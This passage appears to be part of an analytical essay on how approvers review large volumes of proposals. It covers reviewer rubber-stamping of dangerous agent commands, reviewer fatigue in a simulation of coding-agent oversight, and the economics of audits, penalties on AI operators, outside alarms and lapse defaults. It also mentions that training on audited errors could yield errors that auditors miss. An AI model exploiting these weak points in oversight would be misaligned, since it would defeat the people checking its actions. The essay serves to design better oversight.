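No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues explicitly assume a success rate for the reviewers, and their method calculates the lowest rate at which a system would still qualify. That figure is useful because the assumption may be badly wrong. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If reviewers agree with whatever the system has decided, no amount of review would raise a system from 73% to 76%.

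### When advice stops the search

A score can also change how carefully the approver examines a proposal. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this with a model of rational inattention in which a person receives AI advice, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. They judge the result only by the quality of the final decision, because an organisation usually cares about the decision while the approver bears the effort.

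If a proposal can be only one of two things, such as good or bad, they prove that advice never makes decisions worse on average. This holds for an approver who understands how reliable the advice is. With three possibilities it can do harm, and their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treating | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
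|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |
| Mild | 30% | +1 | 45% | 0% |
| Treatment does harm | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

The fourth column follows from the accept-or-refuse formula with λ = 1 and an overall treatment rate of 22.8%. Without advice, the doctor examines patients because some badly need treatment, and also identifies many mild cases in the process. The average value of the doctor's decisions is 0.364 per patient.

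Suppose that an AI system identifies every severe case and provides no other information. The doctor treats those patients at once. Of the remaining patients, a third are mild cases and two-thirds would be harmed by treatment. The test for refusing everything unread gives 0.33 × exp(1) + 0.67 × exp(−3) = 0.94, which is below 1, so the doctor sends them all home without an examination. The average value falls 17.6%, to 0.300, because the loss from leaving mild cases untreated outweighs the gain from treating every severe one. In the model, the doctor is still better off, because examinations no longer take any effort.

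Chen and colleagues call this a shutdown of inquiry. A milder version can occur when some categories matter more than others. In another example, a person sorts cases into three urgent categories worth 30 each and one routine category worth 5. Without advice, the person concentrates on telling the urgent categories apart. Advice that a case is probably routine shifts some of that attention to the routine category, and decision quality falls by about 0.6%. Advice did no harm in their model when all the categories mattered equally.

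Chen and colleagues built these theoretical examples to show that harm is possible, not to measure how often it happens. But an approver's situation can easily resemble the doctor's. If a security scanner clears a code change, a reviewer may not read it and so may miss that it solves the wrong problem. MASAI's design guarded against this by requiring a radiologist to read every scan, whatever its score.

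### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a computer simulation to test whether sending everything doubtful to a person is safest when the score is uncertain. A program scored 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, sent those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer, and let the rest go ahead without review.

Turan assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. The best share of actions to send depended on how much the reviewer could handle:

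| Reviews before tiring | Best share to send | Dangerous actions approved at that share | Dangerous actions approved if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions get through when the program sends the reviewer too few actions, because it misses some, and when it sends too many, because the reviewer gets tired. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were also labeled dangerous, far above any realistic base rate, and one person decided the labels.

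Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands than Turan's reviewer did when exhausted. Sending people like these testers fewer actions would probably help mainly by raising the share of dangerous actions among those they see, which gives even a tired reviewer a reason to read.

Turan's work also illustrates how hard it is to define a bad proposal. Three AI personas with different attitudes to risk labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. A company has to decide which proposals it would refuse after full examination before it can judge how well a score works.

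### What random audits can catch

When an approver uses thresholds or scores to choose which proposals to examine, proposers can learn what escapes examination, and the approver learns little about the proposals approved without it. A random audit samples from all proposals, so the approver can use it to measure what the other rules miss.

An approver who audits 100 proposals from the unread pile and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that accepting the pile is the right policy, as long as the auditors recognise a bad proposal when they see one. If 3% of the pile were bad, a sample that clean would occur only 5% of the time. In the earlier example, refusing unread proposals becomes the better default when 4.8% are bad, and at that rate a clean sample would occur less than 1% of the time.

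Audits can also deter. Suppose a proposer gains *g* when a bad proposal gets through. The approver audits a share *q* of proposals, and auditors recognise a bad one with probability *d*. When they do, the proposer loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. On average, a bad proposal then earns

*g* − *q* × *d* × (*g* + *F*)

A proposer who cares only about the average is deterred when this is zero or less, which means

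*q* × *d* × (*g* + *F*) ≥ *g*

With *g* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *F* = 9, the left side is 9*q*, so the approver has to audit at least 11% of proposals.

If the number of audits is fixed, more volume lowers *q*, and the penalty has to rise to compensate. With 100 audits:

| Proposals | Share audited | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 11% | 9 |
| 3,300 | 3% | 36 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 110 |

If an approver keeps the penalty at 9 while volume grows from 900 to 3,300, proposers make an average profit of 0.73 on each bad proposal. If all proposers had the same stakes, they would all find cheating worthwhile once volume passed 900, and the base rate of bad proposals could jump. In practice their stakes differ, so the base rate would rise more gradually.

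The results are also sensitive to *d*. If auditors recognise only three in ten bad proposals, as might happen with code defects that pass every test, the penalty at 3,300 proposals has to be about 109.

### Carelessness and very large penalties

Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime showed why rare checks with heavy penalties can deter as well as frequent checks with light ones. Since only the checks take attention, this seems to favour very few audits and enormous fines. The audit arithmetic shows some limits to that idea.

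The penalty of 36 deters people who know that a proposal is bad, but most bad proposals are probably mistakes, and the penalty gives a careless proposer little reason to be careful. Suppose extra checking would cut a proposer's error rate from 3% to 1%. With 3,300 proposals, the proposer loses about 1 on average from submitting a bad one, so the extra checking saves the proposer about 0.02 per proposal. The approver would gain 0.42 per proposal if the avoided bad proposals became good ones. The penalty would have to be about 770 to give the proposer the same incentive to reduce errors.

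A penalty of that size would also fall on some honest proposers, because auditors make mistakes. If auditors wrongly condemn 2% of the good proposals they examine, an honest proposer would lose an average of 0.47 per proposal, almost half the gain from having it approved. At a penalty of 36, the loss would be 0.02. Many small firms also couldn't pay 770 times their gain, and a fine that someone can't pay deters them no more than a fine equal to what they have.

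More audits are a better answer when mistakes are the main problem, even though they take attention. Audits that return useful corrections are also better, since a proposer who wants to do good work may respond to corrections without being fined.

### A penalty for an AI system

The formula applies to someone who wants the gain and dislikes the penalty. An AI system that drafts contracts has no money to lose, and the formula can't show whether it would care about a penalty. The penalty has to fall on a person or company that can change what the system proposes.

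That is usually the operator, who chooses the system, writes its instructions and decides how much to test before submitting anything. A fine on the operator works much like a fine on an employer. Its effect depends on whether the operator can tell good work from bad, and someone who runs hundreds of agents may know little more about each proposal than the approver does.

An approver can suspend default acceptance instead of imposing a fine. Suppose an approver normally accepts an operator's proposals unread, but after finding a bad one refuses the next 36 from the same source. If each proposal is worth 1 to the operator, the suspension is a penalty of 36, which is enough to deter deliberate abuse when the approver audits 100 of every 3,300 proposals. The penalty works best against operators who plan to send many more proposals, so faster AI proposers would make it stronger. The suspension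 also protects the approver while it lasts, even if the operator changes nothing.

Suspension fails if the operator can return under another name, as the people curl banned could. An approver who wants to use suspensions has to know who is behind each proposal, or give new senders no credit until they have built up a record, which is hard on honest newcomers.

The programmer who approves a coding agent's commands is often also its operator, so fining the operator would mean programmers fining themselves. Audits are then useful only for learning about the agent. The company that makes the model can act on the results better than an operator can, because a fault in the model affects everyone who uses it and no single operator can fix it.

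Developers could also train a system on the errors that auditors find. The system might then make fewer errors, or it might make errors that auditors don't recognise. The rate of detected errors would fall in both cases, and auditors could tell them apart only by examining proposals differently or more thoroughly.

### Alarms from outside

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why the US Congress seemed to neglect oversight of federal agencies. They distinguished *police patrols*, in which Congress itself examines a sample of what agencies do, from *fire alarms*, in which it gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy. They argued that members of Congress reasonably prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the examining and the complaints concern matters that voters care about.

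Alarms can help an approver find more bad proposals with the same number of examinations. Suppose 99 of 3,300 proposals are bad, and outsiders object to 60% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. The approver receives about 123 objections and can stop about 59 bad proposals by examining only those. Examining 123 proposals at random would stop about four.

These numbers hold only if someone has a reason to look. A contract that overcharges 100,000 residents by $5 each costs them half a million dollars, but none of them would give up an evening to save $5. A rival bidder who lost $50,000 in profit would read every page. Alarms are therefore better at catching proposals that hurt a competitor or an organised group than proposals that do a little harm to everyone. Newspapers and campaign groups can examine some of the proposals that alarms miss, as the editor in Pleasanton did when he spent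 two hours on a consent list.

An alarm also needs to reach someone who can act on it. MPs who object to a statutory instrument often can't get a debate. After the 2002 streamlining of immigration appeals, some people facing deportation may have had no lawyer to raise the alarm. A sifting committee avoids part of this problem because its members have to look at every draft, but that makes it closer to a patrol.

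When drafting gets easier, so does raising alarms, as the curl project found with its vulnerability reports. Each alarm is then another proposal that needs examining, so an approver who relies on alarms may also need a rule for choosing which ones to examine.

### Limits and charges on volume

An approver can reduce the number of proposals instead of choosing among them. Curl limits each contributor to two open pull requests, and fees limit proposers to what they can afford to submit.

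A limit on volume reduces false approvals, but it can also reduce total value. In the earlier example with a fixed attention budget, cutting the volume from 3,300 proposals to 100 would reduce false approvals from 86 to 0.3, but it would also reduce total value from 1,318 to 79, because most of the 3,200 lost proposals were good. A limit makes more sense when the extra proposals are worse than the rest. If 10% of the extra 3,200 were bad, accepting them unread would lose about 3,500 in value.

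Limits also work better when unread proposals fail anyway. Curl loses little by capping requests that its maintainers would never have reached. Contributors who can have only two open requests may choose their best two, which would raise the average quality of submissions if contributors can tell which are best.

A flat charge discourages proposals that are worth little to the proposer, which aren't necessarily the bad ones. If the approver reads nothing, a bad proposal is as likely to pass as a good one, so a charge of 0.5 deters every proposer who expects to gain less than 0.5, whatever the proposal's quality. Some bad proposals are worth a lot to their proposers, and the charge would deter those last. Charges can also give the approver an interest in volume, a concern that Frakes and Wasserman raised about patent fees.

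A deposit targets bad proposals more directly. The proposer pays in advance and gets the money back unless an audit finds the proposal bad, so the deposit is the penalty *F* in the audit formula. Someone who opens a new account after each refusal still loses the money. But with 100 audits for 3,300 proposals, the deposit has to be about 36 times what a proposer gains from each approval. Many honest proposers couldn't afford to tie up that much, even though they would get it back.

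### Letting unread proposals lapse

An approver could also reverse the default, so that proposals nobody has examined lapse. Suppose the approver has time to read 33 of 3,300 proposals in full, and 3% are bad:

| Share of proposals that are bad | Value if unread ones pass | Value if unread ones lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,241 | 32 |
| 10% | −3,564 | 30 |

If 3% of proposals are bad, rejecting unexamined proposals by default loses nearly all of their value, but if 10% are bad, it prevents a very large loss. An approver who doesn't know the rate has good reason to audit a sample before choosing a default. A sample of 33 would contain no bad proposals 37% of the time if the rate is 3%, but only 3% of the time if it is 10%. The approver can also reject only some kinds of proposals by default, such as those from unknown senders.

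When unread work lapses, proposers have a reason to send less, make it easier to read and press for a decision. Companies with a delaying amendment on their SEC filings press for one by calling their examiner. The proposers who press hardest may get the attention, whether or not their proposals deserve it.

Approvers can also defeat a rule that unread proposals lapse by approving proposals without reading them, as city councils do with consent lists and programmers do with permission prompts. If saying yes takes no more effort than ignoring a proposal, the rule will mostly produce quick approvals. To make it work, the approver would have to ban bulk votes for some classes of proposal or require a named person to state what they checked.

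A trial period is a middle option between accepting and refusing unread proposals by default. Unread proposals go ahead but lapse after a set time unless someone renews them. Suppose 10% are bad, their harm builds up evenly, and the trial lasts a tenth of the full term. The average loss during the trial is 0.11 per proposal. If the trial exposes every bad proposal and the approver renews the rest, the average over the full term is +0.70 per proposal, compared with −1.1 for accepting them permanently. Accepting proposals on trial breaks even with refusing them when the trial exposes about 61% of the bad ones.

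A trial period only works for harm that builds up gradually and is noticeable. It would work well for a maintenance contract that overcharges every month. A command that deletes a database does all its damage at once, so a person or a reliable check has to stop it before it runs.
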